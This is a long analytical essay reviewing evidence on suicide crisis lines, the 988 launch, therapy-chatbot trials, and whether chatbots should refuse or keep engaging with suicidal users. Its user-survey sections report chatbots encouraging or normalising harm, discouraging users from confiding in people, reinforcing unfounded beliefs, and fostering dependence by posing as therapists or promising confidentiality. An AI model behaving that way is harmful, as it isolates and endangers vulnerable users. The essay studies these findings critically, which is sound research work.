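A trial at two American veterans' hospitals measured both contact with the Veterans Crisis Line and later suicidal behaviour. According to the VA Office of Research and Development's registry entry, *Facilitating Use of the Veterans Crisis Line in High-Risk Patients*, the trial enrolled about 300 psychiatric inpatients who had not used the line in the past year. In a single session, a therapist discussed what might stop the patient from calling, and the patient then made a practice call with the therapist in the room. Researchers followed the patients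 for a year and compared them with a group that received enhanced usual care.

*Developing and Testing Crisis Line Facilitation (CLF) to Encourage Help-Seeking in Adults* (Ilgen, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) reports preliminary signs that the session made patients more comfortable and confident about using the crisis line. Bornheimer and colleagues, who are adapting the session for 988, write that participants reported fewer suicide attempts, but do not say whether participants called more often. If attempts fell without an increase in calls, the session must have helped in some other way, perhaps by leading patients to think through an earlier crisis. A chatbot's questions about barriers to calling could also reduce risk among people who never call, and a trial that measured only whether people called would miss this benefit.

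## Measuring what crisis lines do for the people who reach them

Getting more people to contact a crisis line makes them safer only if the contact helps. In the earlier model, r was the proportion by which using a crisis line lowers someone's risk of a suicide attempt, and its value of 0.3 was an assumption. Researchers have studied crisis lines for decades, but they have nearly always compared callers before and after a call, rather than comparing callers with similar people who did not call. Their studies provide evidence about how callers feel and which counsellors do better, but much less about r.

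### How researchers study crisis lines

In silent monitoring, a trained observer listens to a call without taking part and rates the counsellor's behaviour and the caller's state. The caller does not have to answer any questions, so this method covers people who would never complete a survey. However, the monitoring protocol from RAND, an American research organisation, excludes callers who are under 18 or do not speak English. Observers also have to infer distress from what they hear, and they usually know whether they are rating the start or the end of a call.

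Other researchers ask callers to rate themselves before and after the call, sometimes with an automated keypad survey. Callers who hang up in frustration don't give a second rating. Madelyn Gould, who has led much of the American research, told the crisis care website Crisis Now that perhaps only satisfied callers respond, or only dissatisfied ones.

Follow-up interviews can cover the days after the call, but each step of recruitment loses people. In 2020 and 2021, before the American crisis line became 988, counsellors asked 1,169 suicidal callers whether researchers could contact them, and 900 agreed. Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 of them, so the sample includes only callers whom a counsellor thought suitable to ask, who agreed, and who later answered the phone.

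Of these callers, 88.1% said that the call had stopped them from killing themselves. But 111 callers said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts when they called, so at least 57 people must have given both answers. They may well have meant that the call helped them a lot, but the callers' answers can't be used to count prevented deaths.

Death records miss very few people, but comparisons based on them can be confounded by severity, because people at higher risk are more likely to use a helpline. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study that matched older users of a Hong Kong helpline with coroners' records over four years. Men who had used the helpline died by suicide at a rate of 86.3 per 100,000, compared with 32.6 among older men in general. The rates for women were 42.8 and 16.7. The helpline almost certainly did not cause the whole difference, and the study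 had no comparable group of non-users from which to estimate its effect.

This study was the only one of the 33 in the review that Hoffberg and colleagues rated at low risk of bias. They rated 80% at high risk. Only two studies randomised anyone, and about half measured outcomes only during the contact or at its end.

Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in a newer review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*, which covered 24 studies, 16 of them on phone or text-based services. They found short-term improvement almost throughout and described the evidence for these services as robust. But they did not appraise the quality of the studies, and Hoffberg and colleagues had already rated several of them at high risk of bias. Most of the studies added since then also lack a comparison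 group, so the newer review shows that people consistently improve after contact but not what causes the improvement.

### Why callers would often improve anyway

People tend to call a crisis line when they feel much worse than usual. An extreme measurement is usually followed by one closer to the person's average, even if nobody does anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In a simple model,

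expected later score = μ + ρ(y − μ),

where μ is the person's average distress, y is their distress when they call, and ρ is the correlation between distress at the two times. Suppose someone's distress averages 5 out of 10, and they call on a night when it reaches 9. If the correlation between that night and a week later is 0.5, their expected score after a week is 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. A study that found an average fall of 2.5 points among such callers could credit the call with only 0.5.

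Over a 20-minute call the correlation is higher, so regression to the mean should matter less. However, suicidal crises are often intense but brief, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *New Report Calls for Research on 988 Crisis Line Effectiveness, Caller Demographics*, which cites a study in which 24% of young people who had survived an attempt said they had decided on it less than five minutes beforehand. Callers may also say they feel better out of politeness to the person they have been talking to.

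The short duration of crises is also the best reason to think crisis lines save lives. If a counsellor keeps someone safe through the worst hour, the call may prevent a death even if it makes no difference to the caller's distress a week later. A before-and-after comparison of distress can therefore miss the benefit to the few callers who would have attempted suicide that night, even while it exaggerates the benefit to the average caller.

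A trial in the review by Spahn and colleagues shows how misleading results from a single group can be. Researchers screened 421 participants for depression and suicide risk, gave them information about support, and directed a randomly chosen group to a website made for men. Suicidal ideation fell about as much in this group as in the other. Without that comparison, the drop among participants directed to the website would have looked like a success.

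### A trial of counsellor training

In the more reliable of the two randomised trials in Hoffberg and colleagues' review, Gould and colleagues used silent monitoring to evaluate a training course for counsellors. They randomly divided 17 American crisis centres into three groups that received the training at different times. Two people from each centre took a five-day course and then taught a two-day version to their colleagues. In 2008 and 2009, observers listened to 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people without knowing which centre had taken the call or whether the counsellor had been trained in the course.

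Callers to trained and untrained counsellors all phoned during a crisis, so regression to the mean should affect both groups equally. The staggered training dates also help separate the training's effect from changes that happened everywhere at the same time. These are the results for callers' state by the end of the call.

| How the caller seemed | Odds ratio with a trained counsellor | 95% confidence interval |
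|---|---|---|
| Less suicidal | 1.74 | 1.39 to 2.18 |
| Less overwhelmed | 1.46 | 1.18 to 1.82 |
| More hopeful | 1.35 | 1.04 to 1.77 |
| Less depressed | 1.31 | 1.01 to 1.71 |

If half of the callers to untrained counsellors seemed less suicidal by the end, the odds would be 1 to 1. With an odds ratio of 1.74, training would raise the odds to 1.74 to 1, or about 64% of callers, so the ratio does not mean that 74% more callers improved.

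Trained counsellors more often explored callers' reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying, but they were no more likely to ask about plans, intent or earlier attempts, so more thorough risk assessment does not seem to explain the result. In a later analysis of the same centres, counsellors' behaviour was more strongly related to how skilfully the trainers taught than to how closely the trainers followed the manual. Copying the manual into a chatbot's instructions might therefore not reproduce the effect.

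Everyone in this trial reached a counsellor, so it compares two ways of engaging with a suicidal person. It is good evidence that the way a counsellor talks affects how the caller seems at the end of the call, but it doesn't show how callers would have fared if they had not called. The observers also listened only to the calls, so they could not tell how callers fared afterwards.

The other randomised trial tested four programmes for people who had called a crisis line because they were worried about a suicidal man. Callers reported fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts among the men after every programme, with no difference between programmes. Neither trial randomised anyone to have no contact with a crisis line, and this one has more serious flaws. The researchers relied on callers' reports of what the men had thought and done, and Hoffberg and colleagues found errors in the published results.

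### Supportive counsellors and poor calls

The quality of calls varies widely. Between August 2003 and May 2004, Brian Mishara and colleagues had observers monitor 1,431 calls to an American network of crisis lines. Hoffberg and colleagues report that these callers' states improved on average, though many individual measures did not change significantly. Callers improved more when the counsellor was supportive and made good contact with them. They were also less likely to hang up on counsellors who showed empathy and respect and worked with them on the problem.

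Counsellors did not ask about suicidal thoughts in 50.5% of calls, and 15.6% of calls fell below the researchers' minimum standard. In four calls, the counsellor told the caller to go ahead with suicide. Twice, the researchers had to start an emergency rescue for a caller at imminent risk because the counsellor had not started one.

These calls are more than 20 years old, and standards have probably improved. In a 2014 study of ten Californian hotlines, counsellors at centres in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. The people Gould and colleagues interviewed rated their counsellors' engagement 13.85 out of 15 on average. But a company that refers users to a crisis line is still sending them to a service whose quality varies, perhaps partly depending on which counsellor answers.

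Helpers' experience seems to matter. In another study by Mishara, observers rated 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec on a seven-point scale of suicidal urgency. Urgency fell in 16% of calls, stayed the same in 76% and rose in 7.8%. It rose in 5.4% of calls to helpers with at least 140 hours of experience and 12.2% of calls to those with less. The lowest point on the scale was thinking about suicide without a plan, so the scale could not show improvement in callers who started there. Spahn and colleagues count this study among those showing a benefit. Average urgency did fall significantly, although it stayed the same in most calls.

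Such studies do not establish that supportive counsellors cause better outcomes. Gould and colleagues found that callers who rated their counsellor more highly were less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since the call. But a caller who has felt well for two weeks may remember the counsellor more kindly, and a less distressed caller may be easier to connect with. The training trial provides stronger evidence on this point because it randomised when each centre's counsellors took the course.

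### What happens after the call

A call could also help by leading to treatment. Hoffberg and colleagues describe interviews with 654 callers whom the American Lifeline had referred to other services. Within about two weeks, 41.9% had followed through. Callers already in treatment were much more likely to use mental health services (76.7%) than those who were not (26.1%). Records from the Veterans Crisis Line suggest faster contact. Among the callers it referred, 91% of those who had used veterans' health services in the past five years had an in-person appointment within a week, compared with 71% of the others. Many in the first group might have had an appointment anyway.

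Some crisis centres call people back. Gould, Lake and colleagues, in *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, studied 550 suicidal callers who had received follow-up calls from 41 counsellors at six centres. About 80% of those interviewed said these calls had stopped them from killing themselves. The study had no comparison group, so this figure has the same weakness as the 88.1% for first calls. Callers with higher risk scores or a past suicide attempt were more likely to credit the follow-up, which suggests that people at high risk value further contact.

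Many callers remain at serious risk after the call ends. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, a study of a Chinese hotline, followed 2,000 young people. The researchers reached 1,656 of them at least once, and 278 of those (16.8%) had a suicidal act within a year. The people they couldn't reach were more likely to have reported high intent during the original call. Even if none of the people they couldn't reach had a suicidal act, the share would be 13.9% of all 2,000. The study had no comparison group of similar people who never called, so it can't show whether the hotline reduced the number of suicidal acts.

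### Chat and text services

Chat and text services matter for chatbot users, who may prefer typing to talking. Hoffberg and colleagues found three studies of chat services and none of text services when they searched in 2018. Researchers have since published more, with broadly similar results. On both the American Lifeline's chat service and Crisis Text Line, nearly half of suicidal users said they were less suicidal by the end of the conversation. In a Canadian study of 146 text users, 78% said they were less upset.

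Gould and colleagues note that Crisis Text Line users with marked depression, anxiety or isolation were less likely than others to find the conversation useful and more likely to feel worse afterwards. If a chatbot refers only its most distressed users to crisis lines, those users could therefore benefit less than the survey averages suggest.

Nearly 98% of suicidal callers told interviewers that their call had helped, while about 67% of suicidal chat users said so in an automated survey. This difference does not show that phone calls work better than chats. Gould and colleagues suggest that the services may attract different people, and that people may answer an interviewer differently from a form. An evaluator comparing the two would have to ask everyone in the same way.

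Spahn and colleagues report that a study of 526 chats with 113, the Dutch helpline, found positive results overall, comparable to those of phone lines. This summary leaves out a lot. According to Hoffberg and colleagues, 20.2% of users seemed to feel better by the end of the chat and 33.1% did not. The study's researchers could rate the change in suicidal ambivalence in only 189 chats. It improved in 18, worsened in 15 and stayed the same in 156.

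*Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved by Training* describes a later, non-randomised trial at the same helpline, where some counsellors were trained in motivational interviewing, a style of conversation that helps people express their own reasons for change. Suicidal ideation fell during chats with both trained and untrained counsellors, and the training made no significant difference. The benefit found in the American training trial may therefore not extend to every training course or to text conversations.

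Chatting with other suicidal people is riskier. Of 106 users of a moderated forum run by 113, 35% felt better after visiting, 53% felt the same and 12% felt worse. This is the one clear exception to the improvement that Spahn and colleagues found, and a reason not to count every kind of human contact as a successful referral.

### Suicide deaths after the launch of 988

In July 2022, the United States replaced its ten-digit crisis line number with 988 and began a major expansion of the service. In a research letter in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026, Vishal Patel and two colleagues used monthly and seasonal patterns in deaths since 1999 to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without the change. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 deaths from July 2022 to December 2024, which is 4,372 (11.0%) fewer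 than the 39,901 expected.

Patel and colleagues then made several comparisons to test whether 988 was responsible.

| Group | Change in answered calls | Suicide deaths compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15–34, ten states with the largest growth in calls | +146.2% | −18.2% |
| Ages 15–34, ten states with the smallest growth | +23.6% | −10.6% |
| Americans aged 65 and over | Less likely to use 988 | −4.5% |
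| Young people in England | No comparable change to a crisis line | No similar fall |

The comparison with England makes a worldwide trend an unlikely explanation, but it cannot rule out other changes within the United States. Suicides fell less among older Americans, which fits with 988 having helped the people who used it most, but something else could also have lowered suicide at all ages and affected young people more. Deaths from cancer did not change, which makes a general problem with the mortality data less likely but does not help explain why suicides fell.

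The low-uptake states are the hardest to explain. The high-uptake states gained about 47,700 calls a month and the low-uptake states about 9,400. That is five times as many extra calls, for a fall in deaths only 1.7 times as large. A straight line through the two groups gives the fall in a hypothetical state where calls did not grow at all:

10.6 − 23.6 × (18.2 − 10.6) / (146.2 − 23.6) ≈ 9.1%.

On this rough estimate, most of the national fall would have happened without any growth in calls.

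The other states do not fit a simple relationship either. Suppose the high-uptake states accounted for 15% of expected deaths and the low-uptake states for 20%. For the national fall to be 11.0%, the fall in the remaining states must have been

(11.0 − 0.15 × 18.2 − 0.20 × 10.6) / 0.65 ≈ 9.5%,

which is smaller than in the low-uptake states. The same is true whenever the high-uptake states account for more than about 5% of expected deaths, and they include New York, Virginia and Indiana. Projections for separate groups of states may not add up exactly to the national one, but these figures give little support to the idea that deaths fell steadily further as calls increased.

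A state with low growth in calls may still have benefited from 988. The low-uptake states already had more calls before the launch, and calls are only part of what 988 offers. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* reports that 18% of contacts since the launch have been texts and 15% chats. Richard McKeon, a former federal adviser on 988, says in Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) that the new text service and much better answer rates for chats were probably crucial. If so, counting calls would underestimate how much young people in these states used the service.

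Around 2022, the pandemic was also ending, and schools, faith communities and social media companies were introducing suicide prevention programmes. In the Miami Herald's *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline*, Jonathan Singer, a professor of social work at Loyola University Chicago, called the decline in youth suicides encouraging but said that "we don't have a good explanation as to why". The effect of 988 as a policy is also broader than the effect of a call. *Is access to crisis teams associated with changes in behavioral health mortality?* describes how its launch led states to expand mobile crisis teams and places where people can stay during a crisis.

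States also did not increase their use of 988 at random. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who researches mental health policy at Syracuse University, points out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states with higher uptake may have been investing more in suicide prevention generally. Jill Harkavy-Friedman of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention was more persuaded. In Shastri (2026), *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, she says the researchers did a great deal of work to rule out other explanations, but she wants to see the result replicated.

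The projection may also have been too high. According to Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026), the suicide rate in this age group rose from about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 to nearly 18 in 2022, then fell to about 15. If the rise was about to end anyway, a projection that continued it would overestimate deaths. Leaving the pandemic years out of the projection did not change the conclusion, which partly addresses this concern.

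Patel also told the Harvard Gazette that the effect looked slight when the researchers first examined all ages together, and that the large fall appeared when they divided the data by age. Young adults were a sensible group to examine because they use 988 most. But examining several groups increases the likelihood of finding a large difference in one of them, and the published confidence interval (8.7% to 13.1%) does not account for this.

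More recent data do not show whether contacting 988 prevents suicides. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows and the Mental Health* reports that contacts with 988 in March 2026 were nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. Suicide deaths at all ages fell modestly in 2024 and were roughly stable in provisional figures for 2025. If the extra contacts prevented many deaths, we might have expected a further fall, but something else could have pushed the number up at the same time.

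A stronger study would use a change that affected only some states. By October 2025, twelve states had passed laws to fund 988 through a charge on phone bills. *Design considerations for developing measures of policy implementation in quantitative evaluations* describes a plan for a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes in suicide deaths, attempts and emergency visits in states with and without such laws. This method removes fixed differences between states and changes common to all of them, but the results would still be misleading if states that passed these laws also improved other services at the same time.

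### What a completed referral is worth

An evaluator can reasonably assume that most people who reach a crisis line will feel better, or at least no worse, by the end of the contact, and that a skilled counsellor will help more than an unskilled one. Some calls also plausibly prevent an attempt. None of this research supports a particular value of r. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a simulation in which Flemish phone and chat helplines avoided 36% of future attempts, but it did not compare counts of attempts among real callers and similar people who did not call.

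The safest approach is to test whether the choice of policy changes as r varies over a wide range, including zero. In the earlier example, uptake was 16% after a scripted refusal and 10% under engagement. To match the refusal, the conversation would have to reduce risk by only 0.6% if r is 0.1 and by 2.2% if r is 0.36. When uptake differs more, r matters more. If 40% of people called after a refusal and nobody called under engagement, the conversation would have to reduce risk by 4% if r is 0.1 and by 14% if r is 0.36.

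The people in these studies mostly chose to call. Someone who calls because a chatbot suggested it may doubt the service more, or may call earlier in a crisis. The benefit of the call also depends on what the person would have done otherwise. They might have told nobody after a scripted refusal, but kept talking to the chatbot if it had engaged. The same call could therefore have a different r under each policy, and evaluators cannot know its value under engagement without measuring the effect of continuing the conversation.

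## Measuring what continued conversation does

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned suicidal people to a chatbot that keeps talking or one that refuses. The closest evidence comes from trials of chatbots as a treatment for depression and anxiety, which mostly exclude suicidal people. Surveys and interviews include suicidal people but have no comparison group.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

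*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth trained on therapy-style conversations. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. For four weeks, the Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot, and they could keep using it for another four. Their symptoms improved more than the waiting-list group's at four and eight weeks, and they rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist.

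Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression. This figure is the change within the Therabot group, so it includes any improvement those users would have had on the waiting list. Because the comparison group was on a waiting list, the trial also cannot show whether people benefited from Therabot's particular approach or simply from having something to talk to.

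*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) partly addressed this by including ordinary ChatGPT. The trial assigned 44 people to ChatMind, an app that offers solution-focused therapy, and 60 to talk to ChatGPT three times a week about whatever was bothering them. Another 43 only filled in questionnaires. After three weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question measure of depression, had fallen by almost half a standard deviation more in each chatbot group than in the questionnaire group. Neither chatbot showed a significant benefit on a second measure of depression, or on anxiety or well-being. ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect only very large differences.

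*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) compared two versions of the chatbot Woebot over two weeks, one using generative AI (81 people) and one following fixed rules (79 people). Because both groups used a chatbot, the trial tested what generative AI adds to a chatbot, not whether talking to a chatbot helps.

| Chatbot | Compared with | Who could not take part | Main outcomes |
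|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | People in treatment for active suicidality | Symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | Questionnaires only | Anyone in psychiatric treatment | Depression, anxiety and well-being |
| Woebot with generative AI | Rule-based Woebot | People with a suicide plan or intent, or an attempt in the past year | Safety and user experience |

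The Therabot trial's exclusion rule, listed in Dartmouth Health's registry entry *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, allowed people to enroll if they had suicidal thoughts but were not in treatment for them, and some evidently did. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal ideation, and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with staff ready to intervene. Michael Heinz, its first author, told Dartmouth that no generative chatbot was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

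Neither the Therabot trial nor the ChatMind trial listed suicidal thoughts or attempts as a separate main outcome. The PHQ-9 includes a question about how often people have had "thoughts that you would be better off dead or of hurting yourself", but the answer contributes at most 3 of the 27 points. Someone's total could fall by six points while this answer got worse. Researchers who used the PHQ-9 already have the answers to this question, so they could report them separately with little extra work.

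These chatbots were also built to direct people to outside help in a crisis. Therabot displayed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. ChatMind redirected users to national helplines when it detected references to self-harm or suicide, so a suicidal participant might have received a response closer to a scripted refusal than to sustained engagement.

Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents. But with only 104 people assigned to a chatbot, the true rate of serious incidents over three weeks could still be almost 3%. The ChatGPT group used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, both now several generations old.

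Combining trials does not fill the gap if they all exclude the same people. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a meta-analysis, deliberately excluded people at risk of suicide. Early product tests also exclude them. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Spring Health tested the company's chatbot on 125 people, none of whom had reported suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks. They measured depression with the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about death and self-harm.

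Depression and anxiety fell over the two weeks, and the statistical model predicted larger falls for people who started with worse symptoms. Regression to the mean produces the same pattern, and this test had no comparison group to distinguish it from a real benefit. The result therefore doesn't show that suicidal people, who tend to have severe symptoms, would benefit most.

Suicidal people can take part in randomised research. In a pilot trial published in 2021, suicidal patients who used the Jaspr Health app received more of the recommended care and were less agitated than those who did not. But they were in an emergency department with staff nearby, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot would affect someone using it alone.

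### What users report

The best-known survey on chatbots and suicide is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Maples and colleagues reported that about 3% of the Replika users they surveyed said the chatbot had halted their suicidal ideation. Replika then ran on GPT-3, a far weaker model than those in use today. These users' suicidal thoughts might have passed anyway, as might those of other users who credit a chatbot, and the survey would have missed people who had stopped using Replika because it made them feel worse. The 3% is also a share of all respondents rather than of those who had been suicidal, so it is not a success rate.

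Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, asked 53 American adults about one memorable occasion when they had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. Most (79%) were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One respondent described the chatbot as a bridge until they could call their therapist in the morning.

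None of the 53 respondents contacted a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept suggesting one. One was frustrated by the repeated suggestion and went to sleep without calling. Only four of the 53 had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal, so this result is very weak evidence about suicidal users, though it seems to contradict the Koko trial, in which about 40% of respondents reported using a crisis service after seeing a list. Recruitment may also have missed people who did call. Someone who followed a chatbot's advice and had a good call might remember that night as the time they called a helpline, and never answer a survey about turning to AI.

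A larger survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), covered 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support and had recent mental health problems. About half had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year, and this group reported similar benefits to the others but more harm. They relied on chatbots more, had more destabilising experiences, and more often encountered what the researchers call harm-facilitating behaviour, in which the chatbot encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged the user from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief.

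| Group | Reported harm-facilitating behaviour |
|---|---|
| No active suicidal thoughts in the past year | 44.1% |
| Active suicidal thoughts in the past year | 66.7% |
| Psychiatric hospital stay in the past year (21 people) | 90.5% |

More frequent chatbot users did not report more of this behaviour, so the amount of use does not explain the pattern. Chatbots may respond worse to severe distress, perhaps because these conversations give them more chances to agree with something harmful. People who are very unwell may also remember or interpret replies differently. Varadarajan and colleagues did not see the conversations, so the survey cannot distinguish these explanations.

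The result is still a strong reason not to judge a chatbot by average satisfaction. Of the 107 people who considered staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges very important, 65 said that AI helped them do so often or almost every time. The other 42 did not say this, and their answers would be easy to miss because three-quarters of users in the sample generally found the conversations helpful. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, another user survey, also found that negative experiences were uncommon, but it warns that users finding a chatbot helpful does not mean it improves their mental health.

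In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, almost 90% of respondents had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and nearly all of them approved. Yet people who saw this suggestion more often were no more likely to contact a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49), but this may be because chatbots make the suggestion more often to users who mention having friends. An evaluator could test this by randomly assigning some users to a chatbot that asks whom they could tell, in addition to giving the crisis line number.

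### How people experience refusals

Tang and colleagues asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate the psychological impact of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, both close to the midpoint of 4. The difference could easily be due to chance. If each person contributed one rating, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.6 to 1.4.

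Across both groups, participants rated the long-term effects of refusals (4.07) as better than the short-term effects (3.49). This fits the idea that a refusal can hurt at first and still lead someone to help. But participants were predicting the effects of refusals in written scenarios, and nobody followed up with the people described. The scenarios also came from news stories and Reddit posts, which overrepresent bad experiences. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves while seeking support.

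The interviews, with six users and ten professionals, are more useful for understanding why the same refusal can have different results. The user who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that "ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance". He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Others felt they could not use the help they were referred to. One user feared that calling 988 would bring the police, and another, told to see a doctor, felt "infantilized" because he already knew that he could. An evaluation should therefore record what help a person could reach before the refusal, since the effect may depend on it.

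Another user responded to refusals from ChatGPT by switching to Gemini. If many people in a trial did this, an intention-to-treat comparison would correctly estimate the effect of one company adopting a refusal policy, but it would underestimate the effect of every company adopting one.

The professionals generally supported referring people to human care but recognised its drawbacks. One said that giving only a crisis number could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them". Another pointed out that therapists also upset clients when they have to act on suicidal intent, but can repair the relationship afterwards. A chatbot that only repeats a scripted refusal cannot do this.

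These accounts come from a small group of volunteers, and many of the refusals had nothing to do with suicide. One followed a remark about alcohol and ageing, and another followed a question about prayer. Studies of people who like chatbots have a similar problem. For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who described chatbots as an "emotional sanctuary" and credited them with better relationships and healing from loss. Even these enthusiastic users wanted better safety guardrails, so people who value continued conversation may still want limits on it.

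Varadarajan and colleagues asked respondents to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it. The most popular reply acknowledged the person and then gave standard crisis resources. Respondents were split on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

The researchers then took the average rank of the three replies that kept engaging and subtracted the average rank of the three that offered resources or a hand-off. Since first place counts as 1, a positive score means a preference for resources or a hand-off. The score was 1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with them, and 0.07 among people with at least two markers of risk. The people at highest risk were therefore about evenly balanced between the two kinds of reply. A company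 that tested its policy on the general public would overestimate support for hand-offs among the people the policy would affect. These preferences don't show which kind of reply is safer, because people in crisis may not want what would help them most.

### Whether chatbots replace other people

NPR reported in August 2026 on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how serious her distress was. ChatGPT had recommended 988 to her, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot prevented her daughter from opening up to other people.

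Reiley may be right, but the chat log cannot show whether she is. Someone may turn to a chatbot because they have already decided to tell no other person, and would have told no one without it. Suicide also rarely has a single cause. The case does show that a person can receive both months of conversation and a referral while everyone close to them remains unaware, and that an evaluator who checked only for the referral would have recorded a success.

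Reiley and her husband chose not to sue. Other families have sued, but their claims remain allegations unless a court makes findings. Even a proven case would not show how often similar conversations end in harm, because these conversations seldom reach court when the user survives.

Chatbots may also behave differently as a conversation grows longer. *The slow drift of support*, a paper cited by Nepal and colleagues, is about chatbots failing to keep proper boundaries over many turns. To detect such drift, a tester has to hold the whole conversation with the chatbot. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* that pasting a conversation's history into a single prompt is a different test. It can leave out the chatbot's earlier replies, and it gathers the warning signs in one place, where they may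 be easier to notice.

Some kinds of reply may encourage dependence. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people relied on AI more if their chatbot acted like a human therapist, promised confidentiality or encouraged them to keep talking to it. These correlations were modest (0.24 to 0.33), and people who already depended on a chatbot may have prompted such replies. The findings are still a good reason to write an engagement policy that has the chatbot support the user without promising to always be available.

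The most common reason respondents gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%). Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so many respondents were holding back from people who might have listened. Someone who always takes their distress to a chatbot has fewer chances to find out how those people would react. For 16.3% of respondents, AI was the only support they used, and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The researchers could not tell whether AI had replaced other support or whether this group had none to begin with.

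If chatbots generally replaced help from other people, we might expect those most willing to use a chatbot to be least willing to ask a person. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern among 58 people with significant depression or anxiety in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*. On average, participants said they would be less likely to seek help for suicidal thoughts from a chatbot than from friends and family or from professionals. Their willingness to use a chatbot was unrelated to their willingness to approach either group.

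After the researchers adjusted for general willingness to seek help, people more inclined to use a chatbot were also more inclined to tell a partner but less inclined to tell a friend. Either result could be due to chance, because the study made many comparisons with only 58 participants. It was also too small to rule out a weak overall relationship. The researchers used Kendall's correlation, which takes every possible pair of participants and subtracts the share ranked in opposite orders on the two questions from the share ranked in the same order. With 58 people, the correlation must be at least about 0.18 in either direction to be statistically significant. The study also measured intentions at a single point in time, so it could not show whether using a chatbot changes what people do later.

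A chatbot could replace human help for some people and lead others to it. Suppose 1,000 people disclose suicidal thoughts, and 300 of them would confide in someone within a month after a scripted refusal. If the chatbot engages instead, 60 of those 300 no longer feel the need to, but 90 of the other 700 use the conversation to work out what to say and then tell someone, so the total rises to 330. Interviews with the 60 would suggest that chatbots isolate people, while those with the 90 would suggest the opposite. A randomised trial would show the net increase of 30, but not who belonged to either group.

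### Adding human review

A company could let the chatbot keep talking while a trained person contacts the user. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tried this with users of Sona, a mental health chatbot. In April 2026, the clinical team received an alert whenever someone reported any thoughts of death or self-harm on the PHQ-9. In July, the participants were new and all had at least mild symptoms, and a language model also checked each conversation after it ended. Clinicians tried to phone everyone who triggered an alert, and in July they could also text them.

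| | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 (13.0%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| People a clinician reached | 25 of 81 (31%) | 73 of 172 (42%) |
| Average time to first attempt | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

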